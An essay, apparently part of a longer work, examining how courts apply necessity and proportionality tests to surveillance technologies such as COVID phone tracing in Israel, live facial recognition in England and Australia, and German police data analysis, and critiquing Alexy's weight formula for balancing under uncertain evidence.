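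The statute, passed in July 2020, allowed the government to call on the agency only if it was convinced that there was no suitable alternative. Four civil society organisations challenged the statute, and the Supreme Court of Israel ruled on it in *בג"ץ 6732/20* (2021). President Esther Hayut explained that under the ordinary Israeli test, a milder measure counts as an alternative only if it would achieve the aim to the same or a similar degree, but that under this statute an alternative could be suitable even if it did less to contain the virus. She based this on the statute's wording and on how exceptional it was to use a security service for civilian purposes. On this reading, the government could not defend the tool merely by showing that it found some additional contacts.

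She also distinguished external alternatives, such as a voluntary app or more human investigators, from internal ones, which meant using the agency's tool for fewer patients. The agency therefore had options other than tracing everybody or tracing nobody.

By then the judges had much better data, which showed that the tool contributed less than first reported. In October 2020 the Health Ministry told a parliamentary committee that about 25% of diagnosed patients had been identified as contacts only by the agency's tool. After the committee's own analysis found discrepancies, the ministry revised its method of matching records. The corrected share was 10.57% in early October and 6.17% by early December. The share fell between those dates mainly because the human investigators, whose number had grown from about 1,000 to 3,000, were finding more of the contacts that previously only the tool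 would have identified.

The messages were also often wrong. More than half of the people who received one objected, and the ministry accepted about two thirds of the objections. *Decision-making during the COVID-19 Pandemic, as Reflected in Court Rulings* (Kremnitzer and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2021) reports Justice Yitzhak Amit's calculation that almost 40% of the messages were unjustified and that some 400,000 people had isolated needlessly. Verfassungsblog's *Tracking Citizens* (2021) reports that the tool flagged people in different flats or on different floors of the same building as close contacts. These figures count people who had not been close to a patient, and exclude real contacts who turned out to be healthy, whom human tracers would also have told to isolate.

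To compare the two methods fully, the judges would have needed the same measure of error for human investigators, who depend on patients' honesty and memory. The government relied on this weakness, but Justice Daphne Barak-Erez gave it limited weight because the phone data were also inaccurate and the legal system generally assumes that people tell the truth. Justice Amit went further and concluded from the data as a whole that the human investigations were more effective than the tool.

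The alternatives may have looked weak partly because the tool existed. About a million people had installed the ministry's voluntary app, against a target of 1.68 million, and the government cited this as proof that the app could not replace the agency. Justice Barak-Erez called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, because few people will install a voluntary app if they know the state is tracking them anyway. The government had also promised 900 more investigators and never hired them. Once an intrusive system is running, the performance of the alternatives is no longer a fair guide to what they could achieve.

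Israel's mission in Geneva reports in *The legality of using surveillance technology* that the judges ruled against the government by six votes to one. They left the statute in force but ended the blanket tracing. From 14 March 2021, the agency could trace contacts only for patients who did not cooperate with investigators or who reported no contacts. To keep using the tool, the government also had to publish measurable criteria for its use.

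Both parts of the remedy follow from the state of the evidence. President Hayut complained that the ministry had presented its effectiveness data inconsistently across documents, sometimes as totals and sometimes as percentages, and had never said which figures mattered most. Without criteria, nobody could tell what result would have persuaded the government to stop. Narrowing the use also meant the judges did not have to decide whether human investigators or phone tracking traced contacts better overall. The tool plainly adds something when a patient refuses to talk, because the interview then produces nothing, but its contribution is small and uncertain when the patient does talk.

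The agency itself had suggested criteria of this kind in December 2020. After a further period of full use, it wanted to routinely trace only the contacts of uncooperative patients. At 3,000 new cases a day, it would also trace the contacts of patients whom investigators had not reached within a day, and it would return to full tracing only above 4,000. Such a scheme ties the use of the intrusive measure to the capacity of the milder one, which an authority can count even when the effect on infections is disputed.

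The government hardly had time to use the narrower power, because in late March a parliamentary committee voted against further tracing by the agency, as the law firm Pearl Cohen notes in *Israeli High Court Orders Gov't to Minimize Cellular-Network-Based Tracking*.

### Facial recognition in Bunnings stores

A private company can face a similar question under data protection law. Between 2018 and 2021, the Australian hardware chain Bunnings used facial recognition in 62 stores. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains in *Administrative Review Tribunal upholds Bunnings' use of facial recognition technology* that the software compared each visitor's face with a database of people the company considered high-risk. In November 2024, Australia's Privacy Commissioner found that Bunnings had broken the law, including by collecting sensitive information without customers' consent.

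The dispute over consent depended on an exemption in section 16A of the Privacy Act. An organisation may collect such information without consent if it has reason to suspect unlawful activity related to its business and reasonably believes that the collection is necessary to take appropriate action. This is easier to satisfy than a requirement that the collection actually be necessary, because a company's belief about the alternatives could be reasonable but wrong.

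On 4 February 2026, the Administrative Review Tribunal decided this point in the company's favour. It accepted that facial recognition was a suitable and effective response to repeat offenders, according to Bright Law's *Case note*. *Facial recognition technology on trial*, by the law firm Gadens, emphasises the company's evidence of repeated violence, threats and serious theft. This evidence shows how badly the stores needed some response, but it doesn't by itself show that more guards or ordinary cameras would have worked less well. To show that, one would want a comparison between stores, like the one a New Zealand supermarket group later made in a trial.

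The tribunal still upheld the findings that Bunnings had not been open enough about the system and had failed to notify customers properly. According to the OAIC, the Commissioner's office, the tribunal also held that the company should have done a "formal, structured and documented" risk assessment covering privacy. Writing such an assessment before launch makes it harder for a company to overlook a less intrusive option, and a court can later check which options the company considered.

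The Commissioner confirmed in the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision* that she has not appealed, and her office has since updated its guidance for retailers to reflect the ruling. She maintains that the technology must meet a high bar. But Margarita Vladimirova of Monash University warns in *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all* that the decision could lead to widespread use in shops and other privately owned spaces. Whether that happens will depend largely on how much evidence about alternatives later decisions require, because many retailers can point to theft by repeat offenders.

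### Live biometric identification under the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU AI Act answers part of the necessity question in advance. It prohibits the police from using live remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a street camera against a watchlist as people walk past, unless this is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- searching for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
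- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable
- locating or identifying a person suspected of one of the serious crimes listed in an annex to the Act, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

Even then, the police may use the technology only to confirm the identity of the specific person they are looking for, and only if national law permits it. They must consider how serious, likely and widespread the harm would be if they did not use the system, and how serious, likely and widespread the consequences of using it would be for everyone affected. They must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and, except in urgent cases, register the system beforehand.

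A court or an independent administrative authority must approve each use. It may do so only if it is satisfied, from objective evidence or clear indications, that the use is necessary, proportionate, and limited to what is strictly necessary in duration, area and the people targeted. In an urgent case the police may start first, but they must ask for approval within 24 hours. If they don't get it, they must stop at once and delete the data and results.

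Suppose the police want to scan faces at a railway station for six hours to find an abducted child. The harm "if the system were not used" should mean the harm that would remain if officers did everything else they could, such as watching the exits with a photograph of the child. Compared with doing nothing, scanning would look necessary in almost every abduction. The Act doesn't explicitly state which comparison to make, so the judge has to ask for this one.

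Article 5 also doesn't set a maximum error rate. A judge who doesn't know how often the software misses a face in a crowd can't tell how much it would add to what officers at the exits can do, but can still limit the search to one child, one station and six hours. The judge should refuse a request to scan every station in the region for a month for any of several hundred wanted people, because that search is too broad however accurate the software is.

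## How intrusiveness is measured

Necessity and balancing both depend on how intrusive a measure is, but intrusiveness has no unit. Judges consider the type of data, the number of people affected, how long the data is kept, the consequences of a wrong match, whether people know about the system, and whether it discourages lawful activity. An authority could measure several of these, but judges often have to rely on assumptions about them.

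English courts have developed their approach to measuring intrusiveness mainly in cases on live facial recognition. The software turns each passing face into a set of numbers and scores its similarity to the faces on a police watchlist. If a score exceeds a threshold, the system alerts an officer, who decides whether to stop the person.

### What an authority can count and what judges assume

Classifying the type of data is a judgement that no test result could disprove. In the Court of Appeal, *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) compared facial measurements with fingerprints and DNA, which also identify a person uniquely. But police can collect facial measurements on a mass scale without people's cooperation or knowledge, which they cannot do with fingerprints. In the High Court, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey,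 2026) later summarised the technology as falling between keeping photographs and intelligence notes on a database and keeping fingerprints and DNA samples.

Covertness is easier to test, because the police can ask people who have just walked past the cameras whether they knew they were being scanned. The police in these cases seem not to have done this. South Wales Police announced their deployments on social media, put up large notices about 100 metres from the cameras and handed out cards. The Court of Appeal still thought it reasonable to suppose that many people did not know the system was scanning them.

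The number of people scanned and the retention period are the easiest parts of intrusiveness to measure. The South Wales system may have scanned around 500,000 faces in about 50 deployments, or roughly 10,000 each time, although some people will have passed the camera more than once. It deleted unmatched faces immediately and matched ones within 24 hours, while the police kept the ordinary camera footage for 31 days. An auditor can check whether the system deletes the faces as intended.

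The consequences of a wrong match depend on the officers as much as on the software. One officer may look at the two photographs, see two different people and do nothing, while another may stop the person and ask for identification. To measure this, a force has to record the number of false alerts, how many led to a stop, how long each stop took and what the officers demanded. South Wales Police set themselves a ceiling of one false alert in 1,000, but this does not limit what officers do after an alert. If the ceiling means one per 1,000 faces, it would have allowed ten false alerts in an average deployment.

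Deterrence is the hardest to measure, because the people it affects don't turn up. Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told the High Court that she had stayed away from a demonstration at the King's coronation after the police announced that they would use facial recognition there. Her evidence shows that deterrence happens, but not how common it is. She is also not a typical protester, since she campaigns against the technology professionally. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, a public body that intervened in the case, also warned of a "chilling effect" on protest.

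A survey could help measure deterrence if it asked people what they had stopped doing, preferably including people who used to attend protests. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) draws on research with 3,920 adults in England and Wales, which covered public awareness of the technology and how acceptable people found its various uses. Acceptability doesn't measure deterrence, because someone can find facial recognition acceptable in general and still avoid a march where the police are using it.

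### *Bridges* and the "very limited" interference

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who lives in Cardiff, challenged two deployments. On 21 December 2017, police scanned faces from a van in Queen Street, a busy shopping area, between 8 am and 4 pm. They were looking for one person suspected of a serious crime, 382 people wanted on warrants and 536 other suspects. The system produced ten possible matches, eight of them correct, and officers made two arrests. On 27 March 2018, police pointed the cameras at the entrance to a defence exhibition where there had been disorder in earlier years. The only match, a correct one, was a woman who had made a false bomb report about the event the year before. The police took no further action.

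Bridges said he had been two or three metres from the van in Queen Street and had seen no signs until he was close to it. The police couldn't check whether the system had processed his face on either day, but they accepted for practical reasons that it had recorded his image. Immediate deletion protects people's privacy, but it makes it hard for anyone to prove that the system scanned them.

In 2019, two High Court judges found that the system interfered with Bridges's right to private life, since even a momentary capture of biometric data is enough. They then applied the proportionality test, looking closely at its necessity and balancing steps, and ruled for the police. The deployments were open, short and limited to a small area, and the police were looking for particular people. Nobody was wrongly arrested, and nobody except Bridges complained. The judges called any interference with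 his rights "very limited", because the system would have processed and discarded his data almost instantly. No officer would have seen any personal information about him, and none spoke to him.

Bridges won his appeal in 2020, mainly because no clear rules limited whom the police could put on a watchlist or where they could use the cameras. (He also won on the police's duty to consider possible bias in the software.) The Court of Appeal therefore did not need to decide whether the deployments were proportionate, but it had heard full argument on the question and decided it anyway. Its view on proportionality is therefore influential but not strictly binding.

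Bridges did not dispute, in the High Court or on appeal, that the police had a sufficiently important aim and that the system served it. On appeal, his lawyers also did not address whether a less intrusive measure would have been enough. The dispute was over balancing. He mainly argued that the High Court had weighed the benefits of each deployment against the effect on him alone, when it should have counted the effect on everyone who walked past.

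The appeal judges rejected this for two reasons. First, he had challenged two particular deployments and had sued over the use of the technology against himself. The judges accepted that it may well be right to count the impact on every person affected when someone challenges a general measure, such as a policy or a statute. Second, they held that the impact on each of the other passers-by was as negligible as the impact on him, and that a negligible impact gains no weight because other people share it. They saw balancing as a matter of judgement and "not a question of simple multiplication".

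### When small interferences add up

Scanning the person behind Bridges did not make the scan worse for Bridges, but the disagreement is over whether a court should weigh the effect on one person or the effect of the whole deployment.

There is a good case for measuring intrusiveness one person at a time. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), imagines a technician trapped in a television station and suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many viewers miss part of the match, because no single viewer's complaint is nearly as serious as his. By the same reasoning, the likely victim of a violent man who is still at large has a stronger claim than anyone whose face a computer scans without keeping a record. If tiny burdens could add up without limit, they would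 eventually outweigh even the most serious harm to one person, and police could use a harmless system in a village but not in a city, where it would scan more people.

But this reasoning applies only when the intrusion is weighed against a serious harm. The Queen Street watchlists in effect covered everyone suspected of a crime in the force's area. Scanlon's argument gives much less support to scanning a crowd for people suspected of minor offences.

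The best argument for Bridges is that the High Court added up the benefits but not the interferences. If Queen Street was an average deployment, the police scanned about 10,000 faces to make two arrests, so each scan contributed one five-thousandth of an arrest. A court could consistently compare that small benefit with one small interference, or two arrests with 10,000 small interferences. The two comparisons should give the same answer as long as the benefit and the interference both grow in proportion to the number of faces. Comparing two arrests with the scan of one man makes almost any deployment look proportionate.

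The Court of Appeal could reply that the last question of the test, as the English courts had put it, asks for a fair balance between the rights of the individual and the interests of the community. But according to Holgate and Farbey, elsewhere in the same judgment the court wanted more precise rules for facial recognition than for ordinary photography, partly because facial recognition captures large numbers of people, the vast majority of whom are of no interest to the police. It is hard to see why the number of people captured should affect how precise the rules must be but not whether the interference is justified.

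Whether to add up the effects on individuals depends on the kind of harm. If each person is only scanned, and the scan leaves no trace, goes unnoticed and changes nobody's behaviour, the total matters little and the Court of Appeal's view is convincing. The number of people matters more in three other situations.

A small risk of serious harm to each person can add up when a system scans many people. In the first eight months or so of 2024, the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition in London produced one false alert for every 33,435 faces. Someone who walks past a camera once can ignore a risk that small, but a force that scanned 1.7 million faces at the same rate should expect about 51 false alerts. Some of these would lead to a stop, which is more than a negligible interference. The Court of Appeal's reasoning in Bridges doesn't cover the people stopped, because it concerned passers-by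 like Bridges, whom no officer approached.

Intrusiveness also depends on how often the same person is scanned. A fixed camera outside a station would scan a daily commuter more than 400 times a year, which differs from a single scan on a shopping trip. The commuter's scans all affect one person, so even someone who agrees with Scanlon that different people's complaints shouldn't be combined can add them up.

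Finally, some effects appear only when a system affects many people. One camera at one demonstration may deter hardly anyone, but if people expect cameras at every demonstration, some will stop going, and those who still go will join a smaller crowd. Assessing each scan separately misses this harm, because no single scan causes it.

The same distinctions apply to the benefits office. If its detector scores 100,000 claims and the office ignores the low scores, multiplying the tiny intrusion of a score by 100,000 adds little. The office should count the 4,950 honest claimants whom the detector flags and find out how many of them lose a payment while they wait for a check. The office would also be adopting a general policy, and even the Court of Appeal accepted that for such a policy it may well be appropriate to consider everybody affected.

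### Grading intrusiveness by data and method

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has a more structured approach. In a judgment of 16 February 2023, it examined laws in Hesse and Hamburg that allowed the police to link separate databases and analyse them automatically. Hesse already used a platform based on software from the American company Palantir. The court held that such an analysis is a separate interference from the original collection of the data, because it can produce new knowledge about a person and may come close to a full profile.

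The severity of this interference depends mainly on the type and amount of data the police may use and on the permitted methods of analysis. The interference is more serious if the data include information about victims, witnesses and others who have given the police no reason to investigate them. A method is more intrusive if it can reveal more about people, is more prone to error and discrimination, or makes it harder to follow how it reached its result. The judges also noted that self-learning systems can be particularly intrusive.

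The judges then required a stronger justification for a more serious interference. If a law permits a serious interference, the police may use the power only to protect particularly important interests, such as life or liberty, and only when there is a sufficiently specific danger. If the legislature restricts the data and methods enough, a weaker justification will do. Hamburg and Hesse had both allowed far-reaching analysis under conditions that were too loose. The judges struck down Hamburg's provision and let Hesse keep using its own, with restrictions, until the end of September 2023.

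This approach works better when facts are missing, because the German judges looked at what the law allowed rather than what the police said they did. They could therefore grade the interference without knowing the software's error rate. If a law permits opaque and error-prone methods, the interference counts as serious until the legislature rules those methods out. The drawback is that police who use the software cautiously may still have to meet conditions designed for reckless use.

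German law also differs from *Bridges* on how to treat the number of people affected. German judges have long treated an interference as more serious if it affects many people who have given no cause for it. In 2018, the same court held that automatic number plate checks interfere with the rights of every driver they cover, including those whose data the system deletes at once. The court did not conclude that such checks are always unlawful, so counting the people affected need not lead to a ban.

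### *Glukhin*: when the match is correct

The European Court of Human Rights considered facial recognition in *Glukhin v. Russia*, decided in July 2023. Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground in August 2019 with a life-size cardboard figure of a prosecuted protester. Police found pictures of his protest on Telegram, identified him and arrested him in the underground about a week later. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles, then less than €300, for not giving notice of his one-man demonstration.

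Glukhin could not prove that the police had used facial recognition, but the judges inferred that they had because the government offered no other explanation for how officers had identified and found him so quickly. The judges held unanimously that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression. They described the technology as particularly intrusive and required the highest level of justification for its live use. They found that catching a peaceful protester over a minor administrative offence fell far short of that standard.

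The police had found the right man, so the case did not involve a false match. A more accurate system would have been at least as intrusive for him. Better accuracy protects innocent people from mistaken stops, but it also helps a government find people who have good reason to stay anonymous. A deployer therefore can't use a low error rate as a general measure of low intrusiveness.

*Glukhin* is compatible with the outcome in *Bridges*. The Russian police identified Glukhin, traced him and punished him for protesting, while the Welsh police never knew that Bridges had been there. The European judges were dealing with one man whom the police had singled out, so they didn't have to decide how much weight to give to thousands of people whom a system scans without keeping their data.

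### *Thompson and Carlo*: a mistaken stop and a narrow challenge

On 23 February 2024, Metropolitan Police officers stopped Shaun Thompson near London Bridge station after their system matched him with a man on the watchlist. Thompson is a Black Londoner who volunteers with Street Fathers, a group that tries to keep young people away from violence. The man on the watchlist was his brother, who was wanted for breaching bail after allegedly inflicting grievous bodily harm on Thompson.

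The officers doubted they had the right man, but they still questioned him, made him prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. They let him go after checking police records on his brother and seeing a picture of his passport on his phone. Big Brother Watch, which supports his case, says that the stop lasted more than 20 minutes and that officers inspected him for scars and tattoos.

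An average error rate would have been a poor measure of Thompson's own risk. The software gave him a high score because he resembles his brother, and it might well do so again whenever he passed a camera while his brother was on the list. Close relatives of wanted people can face a much higher risk than the average for all passers-by, even if that average is one in tens of thousands.

Thompson and Carlo sued in May 2024. The Metropolitan Police adopted a new policy that September and paid Thompson a settlement, and both claimants went on to challenge the new policy. On 21 April 2026, Holgate and Farbey ruled for the police. They held that the policy was clear enough about why and where officers may use the cameras and whom they may look for, so it passed the legality test that South Wales Police had failed.

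The claimants expressly did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, and the judges stressed that legality is a separate question that comes first. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that any deployment in London was necessary or struck a fair balance. William Page of Birmingham Law School makes the same point on the legal blog Inforrm, and adds that the narrow challenge left questions about discrimination and the repeated use of watchlists unanswered. The case was also a missed opportunity to decide whether the effects on everyone should be added together, because the claimants were challenging a general policy, and the Court of Appeal had thought it might be right to count everyone when assessing that kind of measure.

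The judges considered intrusiveness because a more intrusive power needs more precise rules. The Equality and Human Rights Commission urged them to reassess it in light of developments since *Bridges*, but they were not persuaded that the technology or anything else relevant had changed significantly. They repeated that the impact on an unmatched passer-by is negligible and carries no more weight when many people are affected. Yet they also relied on the proportionality section of the new policy as a safeguard, and under that section a deployment is less likely to be proportionate the more people it affects. London's officers must therefore consider the number of people affected, even though the Court of Appeal gave it no weight.

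The judgment contains more data on accuracy than *Bridges* did. The Metropolitan Police commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test the software on footage from real deployments, and kept their own record of false alerts on the street.

| Test or period | Similarity threshold | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test, watchlist of 1,000 | 0.60 | 1 in 60,000 faces |
| Laboratory test, watchlist of 10,000 | 0.60 | 1 in 6,000 faces |
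| Street use, 1 January to 10 September 2024 | 0.60, later 0.62 and 0.64 | 1 in 33,435 faces; 2.1% of alerts |
| Street use, 11 September to 31 December 2024 | 0.64 | None among 453 alerts |
| Street use, 1 January to 10 October 2025 | 0.64 | 12 in total; at least some contact with police in 8 cases |

The recent record is good, but the period without false alerts doesn't prove that the system had stopped making them. With 453 alerts, the true share of false ones could still have been as high as about 0.7%. Big Brother Watch puts the number of faces scanned in 2025 at 4.2 million. If the police scanned at a steady pace through the year, the 12 false alerts amount to roughly one per 270,000 faces. The laboratory found no statistically significant differences by race or gender in false alerts or in how often the software recognised people on the list. But the judgment doesn't give the rate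 at which the system misses wanted people, which is needed to estimate its benefit.

In the laboratory test, a watchlist ten times as long produced ten times as many false alerts, because every face had ten times as many chances to resemble someone on it. This also casts doubt on the reasoning of the judges, Holgate and Farbey, that once a watchlist can locate some people, adding more names involves no more intrusion for innocent passers-by, although that is true of the scan itself. The watchlists in South Wales had typically contained 400 to 800 people, whereas those in London averaged 15,537 in the first eight months of the new policy. A higher threshold can offset the increase in false alerts, but the police will then usually miss more of the people they want to find.

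In those eight months, the Metropolitan Police scanned about 1.7 million faces in 130 deployments, or about 13,000 per deployment. They identified an average of about nine people each time, a number equal to 0.06% of the watchlist. A court would need these figures, and information on what those people were wanted for, to compare the total intrusion with the total benefit.

How easily Londoners can avoid the cameras also affects how intrusive they are, and the two sides disagreed sharply about it. The claimants' expert, Martin Utley of University College London, first estimated that the policy allowed cameras in 85% of the police district, and then, counting only roads and paths, in 62%. The police calculated that the parts of crime hotspots where they could physically place a camera cover 7.6% of London. These estimates aren't directly comparable, because the police figure excludes private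 land and rivers from the area where cameras could go but includes them in London's total area. Neither estimate gives the share of journeys that would pass a camera, which matters more to anyone trying to avoid one. The judges refused to admit Utley's reports because the size of the area has no inherent connection with whether a policy is clear. Such evidence would be much more relevant in a challenge based on proportionality.

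Thompson intends to appeal, and Big Brother Watch has been raising money for it. As of early December 2026, there were no reports of a decision on whether he may appeal.

Parliament may change the rules first. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (4 November 2026) announces a law that would require police use to be proportionate and led by intelligence, so that officers use the technology only where they believe wanted people could be present. With 15,000 names on a watchlist, officers could believe that of almost any busy street in London, so the condition will limit the number of people scanned only if the law also limits the length of the list or requires intelligence about particular people. The government also plans an independent watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules.

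The police have begun to use fixed cameras. A pilot in Croydon, in south London, ran from October 2025 to March 2026 and led to 173 arrests, according to the Home Office. Holgate and Farbey declined to consider what permanent cameras might lead to, because that would be speculation. But such cameras can scan the same residents day after day, so a court judging them will need to know how often they scan each person and how many faces they scan in total.

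## Balancing when the facts are uncertain

After judging how intrusive a system is, a decision-maker still has to decide whether its benefit justifies the intrusion. That decision depends on facts as well as law. For example, a court that finds a fraud detector's benefits greater than its harms has assumed something about the size of both. Lawyers often treat the question as one of law alone, and as *Epistemic constitutionalism* (2025) points out, the factual premise is easy to neglect.

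Robert Alexy's weight formula is the best-known attempt to account for uncertain facts in balancing. *On Balancing and Subsumption* (Alexy, 2003) sets out the formula in answer to critics such as Jürgen Habermas, who thought judges weigh rights arbitrarily or by unreflective habit. Like the English judges in *Bridges*, who refused to treat balancing as simple multiplication, Alexy doesn't expect courts to calculate their decisions. He uses arithmetic to show which judgements a balancing decision needs and how they combine.

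### The weight formula

Alexy starts from what he calls the law of balancing: the more a measure damages one right or principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the competing one. He expresses the comparison as a fraction:

W = (Iᵢ × Wᵢ × Rᵢ) ÷ (Iⱼ × Wⱼ × Rⱼ)

The symbols marked i concern the right the measure restricts, and those marked j concern the right or public interest it serves.

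- Iᵢ is the intensity of the interference with the restricted right.
- Iⱼ is the importance of the aim in this case, meaning how badly the competing interest would suffer if the authority did not act.
- Wᵢ and Wⱼ are the abstract weights of the two sides, regardless of the case. The right to life, for example, has a higher abstract weight than the general freedom to do as one likes. The abstract weights are often equal and then cancel out.
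- Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the reliability of the premises on each side.
- W, without a subscript, is the weight of the restricted right relative to the aim.

Each symbol on the right-hand side takes one of three values.

| Intensity, importance or abstract weight | Value | Reliability of the premises | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1 | Reliable | 1 |
| Moderate | 2 | Plausible | ½ |
| Serious | 4 | Not evidently false | ¼ |

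If W is above 1, the right outweighs the aim and the measure is disproportionate. If W is below 1, the aim outweighs the right. If W is exactly 1, there is a stalemate and the authority may go ahead.

Alexy illustrates the scale with a German case about the satirical magazine *Titanic*, which had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and later a "cripple". A regional court ordered the magazine to pay him 12,000 marks. The Federal Constitutional Court considered the award a serious interference with free expression. The first insult was one of a series of silly captions about public figures, and the court thought it did the officer moderate harm at most. That gives a W of at least 4 ÷ 2 = 2, so the magazine did not have to pay for it. The court considered the second insult a serious attack, which gives 4 ÷ 4 = 1, and it upheld the part of the award for that insult.

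Iⱼ depends on the baseline because it concerns what would happen if the authority did not act. If the baseline is today's caseworkers, the benefits office should count only the 500 extra frauds that the detector finds.

The values double at each step because Alexy thinks that a right gains strength disproportionately as the interference becomes more serious. For cases that allow finer distinctions, he describes a nine-step scale from 1 to 256. On that scale, life imprisonment for throwing a cigar stub into the street gives a W of 256. He doubts that anyone could use an even finer scale, because nobody would know what a "seriously slightly moderate" interference was.

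### Uncertain premises and the cannabis ruling

Under Alexy's second law of balancing, the heavier an interference with a constitutional right, the more certain its underlying premises must be. In *Principios formales*, Alexy (2014) stresses that the reliability variable, R, describes what people know about an interference, not the interference itself. R covers premises about both norms and facts, and where both are in doubt, he multiplies their values. If both are merely "not evidently false", R is 1/16, which greatly reduces the weight of even the strongest reason.

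Alexy allows authorities to restrict rights on uncertain premises, but gives those premises less weight in the balance. Requiring premises known to be true would protect rights more, but such premises are almost never available in commercial, security or environmental law, so parliament could hardly legislate. His argument depends on the standing of a democratic legislature. A benefits office has no such standing of its own, and it can often reduce its uncertainty by checking a few hundred files.

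Alexy's main example is the Federal Constitutional Court's 1994 ruling on cannabis. The legislature had banned cannabis products because it believed they were very dangerous and that only criminal law could control the danger. Opponents thought the danger was small. The judges found that science did not settle the question, but accepted the legislature's premises as "maintainable", which corresponds to "plausible" on his scale.

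Alexy uses the formula to infer a judgement that the court did not state. A ban certainly interferes with liberty, so Rᵢ is 1. Rⱼ is ½. Even if the aim has the highest importance, 4, W is Iᵢ ÷ (4 × ½), or half of Iᵢ. The court upheld the ban, so W must have been at most 1, and the judges must have regarded the interference as moderate at most.

In the later article, Alexy replaces the legislature's premise with the opposite premise, favoured by a dissenting judge. If the danger is small, Iⱼ is 1 and W is 2 ÷ (1 × ½) = 4, so the ban is clearly disproportionate. The court considered both premises plausible. According to him, the legislature may choose between equally well-supported premises, and its choice then determines whether the ban is constitutional.

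### How much evidence a measure needs

The cannabis calculation is one case of a more general rule. If the interference is certain and the abstract weights are equal, the formula reduces to

W = Iᵢ ÷ (Iⱼ × Rⱼ)

and W stays at or below 1 as long as Rⱼ is at least Iᵢ ÷ Iⱼ. For an aim of the highest importance, Iⱼ is 4. A serious interference then needs an Rⱼ of 1, or reliable premises. A moderate one needs ½, or plausible premises, and for a light one it is enough that the premises are not evidently false. Less important aims require better evidence.

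| Interference | Aim of serious importance | Aim of moderate importance | Aim of light importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | Reliable premises | Not permitted | Not permitted |
| Moderate | Plausible premises | Reliable premises | Not permitted |
| Light | Premises not evidently false | Plausible premises | Reliable premises |

This gives the second law definite content, and much of it is sensible. Police who want to search for an abducted child with a tool that barely affects anyone else shouldn't have to wait for a long trial of the tool. But the table also shows that how much the police must know about their software depends heavily on how serious a court considers the interference. If the aim is to catch dangerous offenders, the police need almost no evidence that scanning passers-by helps when the court calls the interference light, but they need reliable evidence when it calls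 the same scanning serious.

### The benefits office that never measured harm

The harm from a fraud detector is hard to know because it depends on error rates and on what officials do with the flags. A ban on cannabis is easier to assess in this respect, because anyone can read in the statute what it forbids. The benefit of the fraud detector may be just as uncertain as the harm. *Beyond the Principle of Proportionality* (2023) describes a similar situation during the coronavirus pandemic, when governments closed schools without knowing how much this would protect public health or harm children.

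Suppose the benefits office's detector does moderate harm, because some of the honest claimants it flags lose payments while the office checks their claims. Catching the 500 extra frauds is also moderately important, and the abstract weights are equal. The office has tested the detector only on old files, so its premises about the detector's benefit are plausible but not reliable.

If the office has followed up the flagged claimants and established moderate harm, W is (2 × 1) ÷ (2 × ½) = 2, and the office must switch the detector off. If it has never followed them up, and moderate harm is only plausible, W is (2 × ½) ÷ (2 × ½) = 1, and the detector may stay on, even though the claimants lose the same payments.

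| | Benefit plausible | Benefit established |
|---|---|---|
| Harm established | 2 | 1 |
| Harm plausible | 1 | ½ |

Measuring the harm cannot improve the office's result, even if the harm turns out to be light. In that case W is (1 × 1) ÷ (2 × ½) = 1, the same as before. Moderate harm gives 2 and serious harm gives 4, and in either case the office would lose its permission.

Measuring the benefit has the opposite effect. If the office compares flagged files with random ones and confirms a moderate benefit, W falls from 2 to 1 even where the harm is established. A serious benefit would lower it to ½, and a light one would leave it at 2. So studying the benefit cannot leave the office worse off, as long as the detector does some good.

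This is a bad result for a formula meant to give rights their proper weight, because it gives a deployer good reason to find out how much fraud the detector catches but no reason to find out what happens to the people it wrongly flags.

There is still a reason to discount uncertain harm. Borowski explains that low reliability reduces the weight of whichever side it affects, and without this rule anyone could defeat a measure by naming a grave harm. A campaigner might allege, with hardly any evidence, that the detector drives thousands of people to give up benefits they need. If the alleged harm counted in full, W would be 4 ÷ (2 × ½) = 4. With Rᵢ at ¼, W is 1 and the detector passes the test.

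The formula gives the same value to a harm that nobody found after a proper search and to one that nobody looked for, even though only the search gives good grounds for doubting the harm. The burden of proof determines who should bear the consequences of an avoidable gap in the evidence, but the formula does not include it.

### Attempts to repair the formula

In *From Constitutional Discretion to the Positivist Weight Formula*, Duarte (2021) similarly objects that uncertainty about a gain or loss may conceal a higher intensity just as well as a lower one, so ignorance is no reason to reduce the weight of an interference. He seems to mean mainly uncertainty about norms, but the point applies equally to an unmeasured false positive rate.

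A simple remedy would be to apply the discount only to the benefit. Alexy's second law requires more certainty as an interference becomes heavier, but it doesn't imply that an uncertain interference is lighter. The remedy fits the legal scholar Julian Rivers's version of the law, quoted by Duarte, in which a more serious violation requires a more reliable assessment that the competing interest will be served. If Rᵢ is always 1, the benefits office gets a W of 2 until it establishes the benefit, whether or not it has measured the harm. But the campaigner's unsupported allegation would then count in full.

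Klatt and Schmidt (2012), in *Abwägung unter Unsicherheit*, propose a step they call classification balancing, done before using the formula, to decide how serious an interference is when the evidence supports more than one answer. Under their rule, the better the support for a more severe classification, the better the support must be for a milder one to be used. If light harm and serious harm are equally plausible, the office must therefore enter serious harm. W is then (4 × ½) ÷ (2 × ½) = 2, so uncertainty no longer lets the detector pass the test.

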